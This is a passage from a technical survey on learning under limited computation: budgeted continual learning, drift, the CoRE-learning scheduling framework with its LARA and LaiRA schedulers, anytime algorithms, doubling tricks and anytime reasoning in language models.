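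In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) limit the learner's computation but let it store every example, because storage is cheap. They estimate that keeping one benchmark's images in the cloud costs at most 6 cents a month, while training on them once costs about $100. The learner gets a fixed number of training steps for each portion of the stream. For a stream of landmark photographs ordered by upload time, each of the 20 portions has about 29,000 images and allows 100 steps with 1,500 images each. Distillation needs an extra calculation at every step, so it gets 67 steps instead of 100.

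Simple replay reached 35.7% average accuracy on landmark images, compared with 26.4% for the best distillation method. On a larger set of everyday images, the two were within about a point of each other. Replay's lead on the landmark images shrank from 11.41 points with a budget of 40 steps to 3.85 points with 400, so some of the other methods might have done better with unlimited computation, the setting researchers designed them for.

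How much of a network needs updating depends on how good its features already are. Training only the last layer allowed three times as many steps in the same budget. This approach ended 23.73 points behind full training when it started from an ordinary network, but only 9.45 points behind when it started from one already trained on a billion images.

Later work by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) tries to avoid skipping examples altogether. Their system, *Ferret*, divides the network into stages that work at the same time on different examples, and runs several such pipelines side by side. They assume that an example loses value exponentially with the time until the learner uses it, and that a dropped example is worth nothing. Other examples change the weights while the system computes a correction, so it estimates how to adjust the correction to the new weights. On 20 benchmarks, Ferret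 needed up to 3.7 times less memory than competing systems to reach the same accuracy. It uses more of the machine at once, which raises the number of operations per second but doesn't reduce the operations per example.

The two-speed system of Arockiaraj and colleagues instead uses a little computation to learn from every image and trains the deeper layers on a sample. It computes its last layer from running totals of the network's features, which become outdated when the deeper layers change. After each round of training, the system passes the sampled images through both the old and the new network, finds the linear transformation that best turns the old features into the new ones, and applies it to the totals. Across four datasets and three computing budgets, the system averaged 9.67 points above the strongest competitor that trains by gradient steps alone. It beat methods that never update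 the deeper layers by up to 4 points on images with changing distortions. A learner with a limited budget can therefore combine a small update on every example with a thorough update on some of them. Most of the gain over gradient methods must come from the small updates, though, since methods that make only those updates trail the system by much less.

### When training once is enough

*Learning from Data Streams* objects to much of this research. It rejects the assumption that streams make computing scarce, and argues that learning from a stream does not require constant updating. If a model is trained once and then left alone, its training computation per example shrinks towards zero as the stream goes on. Translation services work this way because their users rarely supply the correct translation.

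On a steady stream, the objection is right that further training is a waste once the error is low enough. Under drift, it depends on the speed of the drift. Suppose someone trains a mail filter offline until it has no excess error, then never updates it. In the drift model its error grows by v per message, so it will eventually be worse than the least-squares filter that keeps learning from a quarter of the messages.

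| Drift per message, v | Floor of the updating filter (η = 25%) | Time until the fixed filter is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.30% | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.03% | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.003% | about a year |

Training once and replacing the model every year is clearly the better choice when drift is slowest, but at the fastest drift the offline filter would be out of date before anyone had finished checking it.

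Periodic retraining falls between the two. At a throughput of 25%, a learner could collect the latest m messages, train on them while the next 4m arrive, and use the result for the 4m after that. When it makes predictions, the oldest message in its training data is on average 7m arrivals old, compared with 4m for a learner that updates all the time. By the cube-root rule, its floor is about a fifth higher. This increase is modest given that periodic retraining works with any learning method, and a method that needs only 4/7 as many examples, with the same computation on each, would make up for it.

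The overview's stronger argument is that labels are late or missing in most applications. A mail filter, for example, learns the right answer only when a user marks a message as spam. If labels come an hour late, 3.6 million messages arrive in the meantime, which at v = 10⁻⁹ adds 0.36 percentage points of error whatever the throughput. Raising throughput from 25% to 100% would remove only 0.11 percentage points, so in such cases faster labels help more than faster computing. Forecasting is the exception, because the correct answer becomes available as time passes.

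Nobody knows v in advance, and a learner can only estimate it from its own errors, which also vary by chance. The overview recommends finding out how fast a stream changes before choosing a method, and notes that researchers have documented little about the kinds of drift that occur in practice.

### Learners smaller than their world

A learner that is too small to represent everything at once may have to keep updating even if the stream doesn't change in the long run. Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver made this argument in 2007. Khurram Javed and Sutton developed it in 2024 as the "big world hypothesis", which is that in many problems the world is far more complex than any learner acting in it.

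Suppose a company's mail alternates endlessly between two kinds of month, so the process as a whole is steady. In one kind, a spam campaign is under way and 90% of messages containing "invoice" are spam, while in the other only 10% are. A filter with one fixed weight for "invoice", and no feature that reveals which kind of month it is, misclassifies half of these messages whatever that weight is. A filter that keeps adjusting its weight to fit the last hundred such messages misclassifies about 10%, apart from a short period after each change. Its regret is negative because it makes fewer errors than the best fixed weight.

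A larger filter that could recognise a campaign from other features would get the same 10% with a fixed rule, so drift depends on the learner as well as the stream. *Learning from Data Streams* doesn't count the warming of every summer as drift, because it is predictable and so part of the pattern to learn. But the seasons have the same effect as drift on a model with no calendar and no long memory.

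A larger model can reduce drift that comes from the learner's limited size, but it takes more computation per example. In the drift model, the floor depends on a²v/η. For a linear filter trained by SGD, a² grows in proportion to the number of weights d, and on a fully busy machine η falls in proportion to 1/d. Doubling the filter therefore lowers the floor only if it cuts the apparent drift more than fourfold. With least-squares updates, whose work grows as d², the drift has to fall more than eightfold. If the machine has spare computation, η stays at 100% and any cut of more than twofold is enough. These thresholds leave out approximation error, which a larger filter also reduces.

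Javed and Sutton do not expect faster computers to remove the problem, because the world contains other computers and becomes more complex as they improve. This argument applies more to some tasks than others. A learner modeling the seasons from a thermometer that reports once a minute has plenty of computation for each reading. A spam filter, however large, may always have to keep adjusting to spammers who adapt to it.

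## How should several learning tasks with deadlines share one machine?

If a company trains a spam filter, a sales forecast and eight other models on one machine, it has to divide the machine's time among them, and a machine fast enough for one model may be too slow for all ten. Zhou brings this division into learning theory with a framework called Computational Resource Efficient Learning (CoRE-learning).

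Zhou takes time-sharing as his model, which computer scientists developed around 1960 so that many users could run programs on one computer. According to Zhou, operators of AI supercomputers still generally give each user a fixed amount of hardware in advance. Users who ask for too little don't finish, and those who ask for too much tie up processors that others need. Scheduling is easier in an operating system or a database, because the amount of work in a task is generally known when the task arrives. Nobody knows in advance how much training a model needs to reach a given error. The operator can only estimate it by watching the model train, which also takes computing time.

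### Tasks, shares and successes

Zhou calls each learning task a thread. Thread k has a data distribution, a beginning time bₖ and a deadline dₖ. A task bundle consists of K threads and the machine's capacity, which is the number of examples N it can handle in each time step. (The capacity may change from step to step.) A scheduling strategy ψ decides what share of the capacity each thread gets. In every step, the learning algorithm L does the following for each thread that has begun and not reached its deadline:

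1. It collects at most as many examples as the thread's share of N allows.
2. It uses them to update the thread's model.
3. If the thread is complete, it records the current time as the thread's finishing time sₖ.

Thread throughput, written κ, is the fraction of threads that end with a good enough model before their deadlines. Zhou calls a bundle (η, κ, L)-CoRE learnable if there is a scheduling strategy with which L, running in time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, meets these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small ε and δ:

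- In every time step, the shares of all active threads add up to at most η.
- At least κK threads succeed.
- Each successful thread finishes by its deadline, so sₖ ≤ dₖ.
- Each successful thread's model has an error of at most ε.

The first condition is the budget, which lets the threads together use at most a fraction η of the capacity N. This fraction equals the share of arriving data only if N examples arrive in each step.

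Zhou's example has five threads, a capacity of 64 examples per step and η = 0.5, so the threads share 32 examples per step. In the first step, threads 1 and 3 get 16 each. In each of the next two steps, thread 1 gets 16 and threads 2 and 3 get 8 each. Thread 1 then finishes, and threads 2 and 3 get 16 each in the fourth step. By the end of that step, thread 2 has used 32 examples and thread 3 has used 48.

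When thread 4 arrives, thread 2 looks unpromising, so the scheduler gives all the computing power to threads 3 and 4. Thread 5 arrives one step later with very little time before its deadline. The scheduler gives it as much power as possible, and when thread 3 looks close to success, thread 3 gets the rest and thread 4 has to wait. Threads 1, 3 and 4 succeed, thread 5 misses its deadline, and thread 2's model is not good enough. With three successes out of five, κ = 0.6, so the bundle is (0.5, 0.6, L)-CoRE learnable.

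### How the definition differs from PAC learning

The ε and δ come from PAC learning, where a learner must be able to reach arbitrarily small ε and δ given enough examples. A thread can process only a limited number of examples before its deadline, so Zhou requires only that ε and δ be acceptable. Suppose a thread learns one of the 3.5 billion mail rules and gets all 32 examples per step for ten steps. With 320 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for finite classes guarantees an error of at most about 0.08. A user who wants a guarantee of 0.01 needs a later deadline or a faster machine.

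PAC learnability also concerns a whole class of rules and every distribution, while CoRE learnability concerns one bundle and one learner. Under the literal definition, any bundle is learnable, because a learner with the right answers built in could return them at once. Requiring polynomial running time doesn't exclude such a learner, and it hardly restricts anything when ε and δ are fixed. The definition is therefore informative only when L is a general method, such as SGD on a given network.

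### Two tasks and 150 examples

Consider two tasks with the same deadline. Task A's loss after s examples is s^(−1/2), and its target is 0.1. Task B's loss is 2s^(−1/2), and its target is 0.2. Each task needs 100 examples, but the machine can process only 150 in total before the deadline.

| Schedule | Examples for A and B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average loss | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
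| Equal shares | 75 and 75 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.173 | 0 |
| A first | 100 and 50 | 0.100 | 0.283 | 0.191 | 1 |
| B first | 50 and 100 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 1 |

If the two tasks share the machine equally, both fail. Running either one first saves that task, but no schedule can save both, because that takes 200 examples. Zhou describes a similar case, in which a scheduler moves computing from a thread that has hardly improved for five rounds to one whose error is still falling fast. This also lowers the average error in his example. In the table, running one task first lowers the average error only if that task is B.

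κ rises in jumps as the machine's capacity grows. If the machine serves one task at a time, κ is ½ for any capacity from 100 to 199 examples, and then rises to 1. If the tasks share the machine equally, κ is zero until the capacity reaches 200.

### When the scheduler knows how much each task needs

If the operator knew how long each task would take on the whole machine, choosing which tasks to finish on time would be an old and easy problem. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) describes a method by Moore and Hodgson that takes time of order n log n for n tasks. The method adds tasks to a list in order of deadline. Whenever the list becomes too long to finish by the newest task's deadline, it removes the longest task.

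For example, suppose four tasks are ready now. P needs 4 hours and is due in 5, Q needs 3 and is due in 6, R needs 2 and is due in 7, and S needs 3 and is due in 8. P fits alone, but P and Q together take 7 hours, so Q would be late and the method removes P. Adding R brings the total to 5 hours and adding S brings it to 8, so Q, R and S all finish on time. Giving the tasks equal shares of the machine would finish only R and S on time. Always working on the task with the nearest deadline would finish only P on time, because each later task would use machine time and still miss its deadline.

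### LARA

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Adaptive Resource Allocation*, built the first practical scheduler for CoRE-learning, called LARA. It has to estimate how much training each task needs, and does so from the task's own loss curve. LARA assumes that the training loss after s examples is roughly

a · s^(−b),

for some positive constants a and b. The logarithm of the loss is then ln a − b ln s, a straight line in ln s. LARA fits this line by least squares, giving recent losses more weight because they are a better guide to the future. The fitted curve reaches a target ε at

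s = (a/ε)^(1/b)

examples, and LARA subtracts the number already used.

Small errors in the fit can greatly change the predicted number of examples. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a target of 0.1, the task needs 100 examples, but the prediction is 167 if b is estimated as 0.45 and 66 if it is estimated as 0.55. LARA therefore starts by exploring, dividing the machine equally among new tasks until each has processed a set number of examples. It then updates its predictions every second and chooses which tasks to pursue by the same rule as Moore and Hodgson's method. The task with the earliest deadline gets just enough of the machine to finish on time, and later tasks share what is left.

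Wang, Yu and colleagues proved that this choice is optimal for the tasks present at that moment, if the predictions are right. They tested LARA on five image classifiers and on ten mixed tasks (images, text, audio and game playing). They ran the mixed tasks with two sets of target losses.

| Strategy | Five image models | Ten mixed tasks, first targets | Ten mixed tasks, second targets |
|---|---|---|---|
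| Equal shares | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Nearest deadline first | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| LARA | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The experimenters chose the deadlines and targets, and deliberately included hard tasks with early deadlines, which suits a scheduler that can give up on a task. On the mixed tasks, LARA beat the better of the two simple rules by two tasks in one case and by one in the other. LARA's advantage is that an operator would not know in advance which simple rule to use, because the better one changed with the targets. LARA's allocation rule matters as well as its predictions. Two greedy schedulers that used the same predictions but always favoured the least demanding task finished only two of the five image models.

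Exploration took 335 seconds, because each image model had to process 8,000 examples, and the first deadline was at 500 seconds. Training during exploration also counts as progress, so only the time spent on the one model that LARA then abandoned, at most about a fifth of the total, brought no benefit. But LARA couldn't favour urgent tasks during those 335 seconds. In tests on the mixed tasks, it did best when the threshold was between 4,000 and 6,000 examples.

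### LaiRA

*CoRE-Learning with Look-Ahead and Immediate Resource Allocation* (Wang, Liu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the fixed exploration phase. Its scheduler, LaiRA, gives each time slice to a single task. At the start of a slice, it does three things.

First, LaiRA drops tasks that it predicts will miss their targets. In practice, the slope and height of the line that LARA fits drift during training, so LaiRA tracks both with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The filter also estimates how fast the slope and height are changing and whether that change is speeding up. LaiRA then predicts the loss that the task would reach if it got the whole machine until its deadline. If even that loss is above the target, the task gets no machine time. LaiRA repeats the check at every slice, but a dropped task no longer trains, so it produces no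 new measurements that could show the prediction was wrong.

Second, LaiRA sets the length of the slice. It makes the slice longer when its recent predictions have become more accurate and shorter when they have become less accurate. Longer slices mean fewer switches between tasks.

Third, it scores each remaining task by dividing the rate at which the loss is expected to fall over the next slice by the rate the task needs to reach its target by the deadline. Both rates are slopes on the logarithmic plot. Suppose A and B from the earlier example have used 25 examples each, and the machine can process 100 more. A's loss is 0.2, so it has to halve while the number of examples A has used grows at most fivefold. The required slope is ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. The expected slope is 0.5, so A's score is 1.16, and B's is the same. If A gets the next ten examples, its score rises to 1.21 and B's falls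 to 1.10. LaiRA therefore keeps running A until it reaches its target, and drops B once B can no longer reach 100 examples.

The example leaves out uncertainty. LaiRA's score uses an optimistic prediction, the lowest loss that is plausible given the losses so far. A task with few recorded losses has a wide plausible range and therefore a higher score, so it gets some training time without a separate exploration phase. Wang, Yu and colleagues had tried optimism in LARA without success, because it lowered the estimate of how many examples a task needed, and tasks could get too few to finish. In LaiRA, optimism only affects which task goes next.

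### Six tasks against three

Wang, Liu and Zhou compared the schedulers on ten mixed tasks with deadlines between 500 and 1,400 time units. LaiRA finished six. LARA, equal shares and simple rotation among the tasks finished three each. Successive halving finished one, which is unsurprising because it aims to find a single best model by repeatedly discarding the worst ones. LaiRA also did best on ten image models and on bundles of up to 100 tasks, where it switched between tasks far less often than LARA.

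LARA did no better here than equal shares, although it had clearly beaten them in its own paper. Its exploration phase probably explains much of this. A threshold of 8,000 examples would take 684 time units on these ten tasks, by which time the first deadline has passed. Slow models take longest to reach a threshold counted in examples, and one audio model, which processes 33 examples per time unit, would account for 242 of those units. The LaiRA team designed the bundle, so a different set of deadlines could favour LARA more. A lead of three tasks on one bundle of ten is also modest evidence.

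The team also removed LaiRA's components one at a time. Without the check for hopeless tasks, LaiRA finished only two of the ten mixed tasks, so the check accounts for most of the gain. Removing the optimistic predictions also reduced the number of successes. Using slices of fixed length did not, but it caused more switching.

Prediction takes little time. One update of LaiRA's Kalman filter took about 4 milliseconds, compared with about half a millisecond for LARA's line fit and 3 seconds for M4, a more elaborate curve-fitting method. The filter was the most accurate when it had seen less than a fifth of the curve, and with more data the line fit did well too. For 100 tasks, the filter would need about 0.4 seconds per slice, which would seriously cut into training time if slices lasted one second and the predictions ran on the hardware that trains the models. LARA avoids this by predicting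 on the ordinary processor while the graphics processors (GPUs) train.

### What the two schedulers assume

Both schedulers count a task as successful when its training loss reaches the target, while Zhou's definition refers more generally to learning performance. Too many passes can lower the training loss while raising the error on new data, so a user who wants a good model would also have to use computing time to check it on examples it has not trained on.

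They also assume that a task's speed is proportional to its share of the machine. This is reasonable if tasks take turns on one processor and switching is fast, but less so if the operator divides many GPUs among them. *Dynamic Core Allocation for Malleable Jobs with Unknown Speed-up Parameters* (2026) points out that extra GPUs bring diminishing returns in model training, and that it is unnatural to assume the relationship between GPUs and speed stays fixed during a job. In the example with A and B, suppose each task could train at more than two thirds of full speed on half of the GPUs. Both would then process over 100 examples by the deadline, so equal shares would save both tasks, while LaiRA's rule of one task at a time would save one.

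### Is there a schedule, and can anyone find it?

Zhou's definition requires only that a good schedule exist, even if nobody could have chosen it without knowing the loss curves in advance. Suppose 100 tasks have the same deadline and identical loss curves for the first 100 examples. After that, 99 of them stall for good, and one goes on to reach its target at 500 examples. If the machine can process 1,000 examples before the deadline, a schedule that gives enough of them to the right task will finish it, so the bundle is learnable with κ = 1%. A scheduler that cannot tell the tasks apart has to try them one by one, and it uses 100 examples on each one that stalls. After five wrong attempts, 500 examples are left, just enough for one more task to reach its target. The scheduler can therefore try at most six tasks, and its chance of success is 6%.

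Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, proved a general limit of this kind. A learner has T turns and k options, and an option's reward grows each time the learner picks it, but by less each time. In their hard case, all options improve identically for T/√k turns, and then all but one stop improving. The learner can test at most √k of the options for long enough to find the good one, so its expected total reward is at most 3/√k of the best possible, or 30% with 100 options. They also give a randomised method that gets within a constant factor of this limit if it knows the best option's final reward, and within a further factor of log k if it does not. The limit applies to total reward, and a version of it applies to the best single reward, but neither result covers the number of deadlines met.

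Such hard cases need loss curves that look alike and then diverge. LARA's assumption excludes them, because two noise-free points on a power-law curve determine the rest of it. A guarantee for real loss curves would have to fall between LARA's and the worst-case one. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) proves better guarantees when rewards level off in a sufficiently regular way. It also describes a family of methods that identify the best option on well-behaved curves and keep the worst-case guarantee otherwise. The paper shows how many past problems a designer needs to choose a good method from this family. A computing centre could use the loss curves of earlier jobs to make this choice.

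### Easy tasks and task weights

Counting successes favours easy tasks. If a machine can process 1,000 examples, a scheduler that maximises κ will finish ten tasks that need 100 examples each and ignore one that needs all 1,000, however important it is. A user could also get more machine time by splitting a task into several small ones or setting a loose target.

Zhou acknowledges that maximising κ may favour easier threads and replies that an operator can give important threads more weight. This would fix the objective but make scheduling harder. With a common deadline, choosing the tasks with the greatest total weight is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Moore and Hodgson's method still works if a shorter task never has a smaller weight than a longer one, but weights are meant to protect long, important tasks, which can violate that condition. If the weights are small whole numbers,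 the problem is still manageable, because a known method takes time proportional to the number of tasks times their total weight. Neither LARA nor LaiRA uses weights.

### Which bundles are learnable?

CoRE-learning has no counterpart of the VC dimension for determining which bundles are learnable, and Zhou's paper contains no error bound. He expected proofs to follow once there were concrete algorithms. LARA's theorem covers only the allocation step, and Wang, Yu and colleagues left a learnability guarantee for the whole process as an open problem. LaiRA's theorem bounds the distance between its fitted line and the task's future loss curve, and the bound loosens as the curve drifts more. The theorem does not predict how many tasks will finish, and LaiRA's confidence range uses only the part of the bound that comes from noise.

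A simple sufficient condition follows from PAC bounds and Moore and Hodgson's method. Suppose ten mail filters each have to learn one of the 3.5 billion rules with an error of at most 0.1, with a probability of at most 0.05 that any of them fails. If each filter is allowed a failure probability of 0.005, the bound for finite classes gives 273 examples per filter. At 32 examples per step, a machine can process 1,920 examples in 60 steps, enough for seven filters. The bundle is therefore CoRE learnable with κ = 0.7, and the operator can find the schedule without looking at loss curves.

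This condition is usually much stricter than necessary. PAC bounds hold even for the worst-case distribution, so most filters would reach the target with fewer examples, and a scheduler that monitors their progress might finish all ten. For neural networks, the known bounds are often too loose to give a useful number.

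## What can a learner guarantee if it may be stopped at any moment?

In Zhou's framework, the scheduler knows every task's deadline from the start. But often nobody knows how long a program will have, because a user may want an answer early or a more urgent job may take over the machine. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described such algorithms in a 1988 paper on planning under time pressure. According to Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), these algorithms suit problems where finding the best answer is infeasible or not worth the computation.

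### Interruptible and contract algorithms

An algorithm's performance profile is a function Q(t) that gives the quality of its answer after time t. For a learner, quality might mean accuracy on new data. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of anytime algorithm. One kind, the interruptible algorithm, can stop at any time t and return an answer of quality Q(t). The least-squares mail filter is interruptible because after every message it holds the best weights for the messages it has processed.

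A contract algorithm must receive its running time in advance. For example, a learner given an hour might pick the largest network it can train in that time. If stopped after half an hour, it has only a half-trained network, and it may gain little from a second hour. But contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, so it is useful to be able to turn them into interruptible ones.

### Why the conversion costs a factor of four

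The standard method, which Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 1991, is to run the contract algorithm for 1 second, then start it again from scratch for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, the program returns the answer from the longest run it has completed.

The run of length 2ᵏ ends after 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 seconds. The worst time to interrupt is just before the next run ends, at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 seconds, when the longest completed run still has length 2ᵏ. That time is less than 4 · 2ᵏ, so after t seconds the program has completed a run of at least t/4 seconds. After 60 seconds, it can return the result of a 16-second run, because the 32-second run will not end until second 63.

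This worst-case ratio is called the acceleration ratio. A machine that many times faster would make up for not knowing the stopping time. Zilberstein et al. (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best sequences of runs, and on a single processor none has a ratio below 4. The proof is short. Let Sₖ be the total length of the first k runs, which we can assume get longer each time. Just before run k + 1 ends, the program has used Sₖ₊₁ seconds and its longest completed run took Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁. An acceleration ratio of R therefore requires

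Sₖ₊₁ ≤ R · (Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁).

Let pₖ = Sₖ₊₁/Sₖ be the factor by which the total grows. Dividing Sₖ₊₁ ≤ R(Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁) by Sₖ gives pₖ ≤ R(1 − 1/pₖ₋₁). If the growth factor ever stays the same or rises from some value p, then R must be at least p²/(p − 1), which is at least 4 because p² − 4(p − 1) = (p − 2)² ≥ 0. If the growth factor keeps falling forever, it approaches a limit, and the same bound holds with p equal to that limit. The bound equals 4 only at p = 2, when the total doubles each time. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are essentially the only ones that reach 4.

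For a learner whose excess error falls as 1/√t, a factor of 4 in time at most doubles the error. The factor is only about 2 just after a run ends, because that run took about half of the total time so far. If the designer can predict the stopping time, they can multiply all the run lengths by a constant so that one run ends at the predicted moment. The worst-case factor is still 4 if the prediction is wrong. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) shows how to recompute the schedule each time a new prediction comes in.

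Extra processors also help. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with m processors, each running its own sequence of contracts, the best possible ratio is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten. The bounds apply when every run starts from scratch, so an algorithm that can reuse results from its previous run may do better.

### When time has a price

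Sometimes the program itself has to decide when to stop, because waiting is expensive. Suppose quality follows the profile 1 − e^(−t/τ) and every second costs c, in the same units as quality. The program should continue as long as another second brings more than it costs. The slope of the profile is e^(−t/τ)/τ, and setting it equal to c gives the stopping time

t = τ ln(1/(cτ)).

With τ = 2 seconds and c = 0.1, the program should stop after about 3.2 seconds. Its quality is then 1 − cτ = 0.8, and subtracting the penalty for time leaves 0.478. Continuing until its quality reaches 0.9 would take 4.6 seconds and leave only 0.44. If cτ is 1 or more, the program shouldn't start.

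The rule needs an estimate of τ, but a rough one is enough. A program that uses an estimate of 3 stops after 3.6 seconds and gets 0.475, almost the same as before. One that uses an estimate of 1 stops after 2.3 seconds and gets 0.453.

The rule depends on diminishing returns. If a neural network makes no progress for a while and then improves quickly, comparing the slope with c would stop training before the improvement begins.

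### Averaged SGD as an anytime learner

In least-squares regression, the bound on one-pass SGD's excess error holds for every number of examples n, with a step size that does not depend on n. SGD with a constant step size is therefore an interruptible learner if it returns the running average of its weights. Keeping this average takes about d extra operations per example. Without averaging, the weights keep fluctuating around the best ones and the excess error stops falling.

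With more features than examples, a learner that may be stopped at any moment cannot always rely on a constant step size. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of problem as Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, where the variance of the features falls with exponent α and r measures how simple the target is. On hard problems, where one pass is not enough for the best rate, a learner can use a constant step size with averaging without knowing the number of examples, n. On easy problems, the best constant step size shrinks as n grows. For α = 2 and r = ½, it is proportional to n^(−1/3), so a learner that plans for a thousand examples and then receives a million uses steps ten times too large.

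Meterez and colleagues proved that the learner can avoid this by shrinking the step size as t^(−γ*), where t counts the examples so far and γ* = 1 − α/(2rα + 1). In this case γ* is ⅓. If the learner also averages its weights over a fixed share of the most recent steps, it can reach an error of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate up to logarithms, without knowing n. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and covers easy problems up to 2rα + 1 = 2α.

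They also tested the idea on language models with 150 and 300 million parameters. Language models usually train with a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size along a cosine curve towards a preset end. Partway through, a long cosine run did much worse than shorter runs planned to end at that point. A single run with weight averaging and a step size either constant or proportional to 1/√t came close to the separately tuned cosine runs at almost every length. The smaller model trained on up to 32 times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends for its size.

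For this first comparison, the team chose the single run's settings after seeing the results at all lengths. They also chose settings using only the run with four times the recommended text. Those settings still worked at every greater length they tested, but left a gap at the recommended length. Both models are small by current standards.

### The price of stopping gradient descent early

Not knowing the stopping time can change the convergence rate of ordinary gradient descent. On smooth convex problems, the error after N steps of constant size is on the order of 1/N. The "silver" schedule of Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo mixes in occasional very long steps and improves this to N^(−1.271), but only if the designer fixes N in advance. As *Lower Bounds for Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (2026) explains, the long steps can temporarily increase the error, so stopping just after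 one may give a poor answer.

Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *Open Problem*, asked whether any schedule could guarantee a rate faster than 1/N at every stopping time. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*, gave one that guarantees N^(−1.119). Jung, Cho and Yun (2026), in *Stronger Lower Bounds for (Non-)Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*, proved that no schedule fixed in advance can guarantee better than N^(−1.184) at every stopping time. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to a millionth takes about 52,000 steps with the silver schedule and at least 117,000 with any schedule fixed in advance whose guarantee holds at every stopping time.

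The lower bound applies to an algorithm that has to return its current weights. A learner with room for a second copy of the weights can run silver schedules of increasing length and return the result of the last completed one. It keeps the rate of N^(−1.271) and loses at most a factor of 4 in steps, which corresponds to a factor of about 6 in error.

### The doubling trick

An online learner has a harder time with restarts, because it makes predictions all the way through and every mistake counts. The usual method when the number of rounds is unknown is the doubling trick, which Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace back to a 1995 paper by Peter Auer and colleagues. The learner plans for 1 round, then restarts and plans for 2, then 4, and so on. If its regret over a block of m rounds is √m, the total after T rounds is at most

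1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2ᵏ) ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1)) · √T ≈ 3.41√T,

where 2ᵏ, the length of the last block, is at most T. Besson and Kaufmann calculated that multiplying the horizon by 2.62 each time is best for this kind of bound, but it only lowers the constant to 3.33.

The regret still grows at the same rate, but average regret falls as 1/√T, so a learner with 3.41 times the regret needs almost 12 times as many rounds to reach the same average. Online gradient descent can avoid restarts by using step sizes proportional to 1/√t. Its standard regret bound is then only 1.5 times the bound for a known horizon.

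If a learner has logarithmic regret, doubling the horizon at each restart raises its total regret to order (ln T)², because each block adds regret proportional to the logarithm of its length. After a million rounds the learner has restarted about 20 times, and these logarithms add up to almost ten times ln T. Besson and Kaufmann showed that making the horizons grow much faster, for example by squaring the horizon at each restart, fixes this. The logarithms of the block lengths then double, so their sum is at most twice the last one. Since the last horizon is at most T², the sum is at most 4 ln T. But squaring is risky when regret grows as √T, because a learner that plans for T² rounds may have regret of order T.

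They tested this on bandit problems, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. With nine options and 45,678 rounds, plain doubling did clearly worse than the original algorithm, which knew the number of rounds. Squaring the planned number of rounds at each restart, starting from 200, did about as well as the original until the restart at round 40,000.

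The same conversion works when the goal is to identify the best option by the end. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), the guarantee for the doubling version begins at about four times the budget the original method needs. Doubling alone isn't enough when there are fewer trials than options. *Box Thirding* (2026) describes a workaround that searches a small subset of the options and then larger ones, but this makes poor use of the results from earlier subsets.

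### Using whatever time there is

Some learners can use extra time to improve their answer without restarting. Saher Esmeir and Shaul Markovitch developed such methods for decision trees. Suppose a message is spam when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, so an ordinary tree learner, which picks the test with the greatest immediate gain, has no reason to start with either. Their learner grows several random trees beneath each candidate test and picks the test with the smallest tree. A very small tree fits the examples under either of the two relevant features, so the learner picks one of them. The more random trees it grows, the better its choices tend to be. This takes far more computation per example than a Hoeffding tree, which only updates counts, so it suits a learner with few examples and plenty of time.

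The time available to label an input can also vary. In 2006 Ken Ueno and colleagues designed an anytime version of nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. Their method sorts the stored examples from most to least useful, compares the input with them in that order until the next input arrives, and then returns the label of the best match so far.

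The mail machine performs 10⁹ operations per second and each comparison takes 2,000, so it has time for 5,000 comparisons per message when 100 messages arrive per second, but only 50 in a burst of 10,000 messages per second. A filter that always makes 500 comparisons would leave the machine idle 90% of the time in the quiet period and fail to label 90% of the messages in the burst.

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) defines anytime reasoning as doing well at every limit on the length of that reasoning. It describes an earlier system, AnytimeReasoner, that cuts the reasoning off at a random length during training and trains a separate component to answer from the partial reasoning. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains one model for search budgets from 1 to 5. Its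 training procedure more often picks budgets at which the model does badly, and within about 50 steps it was picking the smallest budget most often.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) summarises such a model by an index, the area under its performance profile as a share of the largest possible area. Suppose model X scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning, and model Y scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If 0.8 is the best score any model reaches, X has an index of 0.875 and Y of 0.625, although they are equally good with 4,000 tokens. When two profiles cross, the better model depends on the budget, so a single number can mislead. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) argues that a comparison made before the budget is known should let the user choose an algorithm later.

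### Bounded optimality

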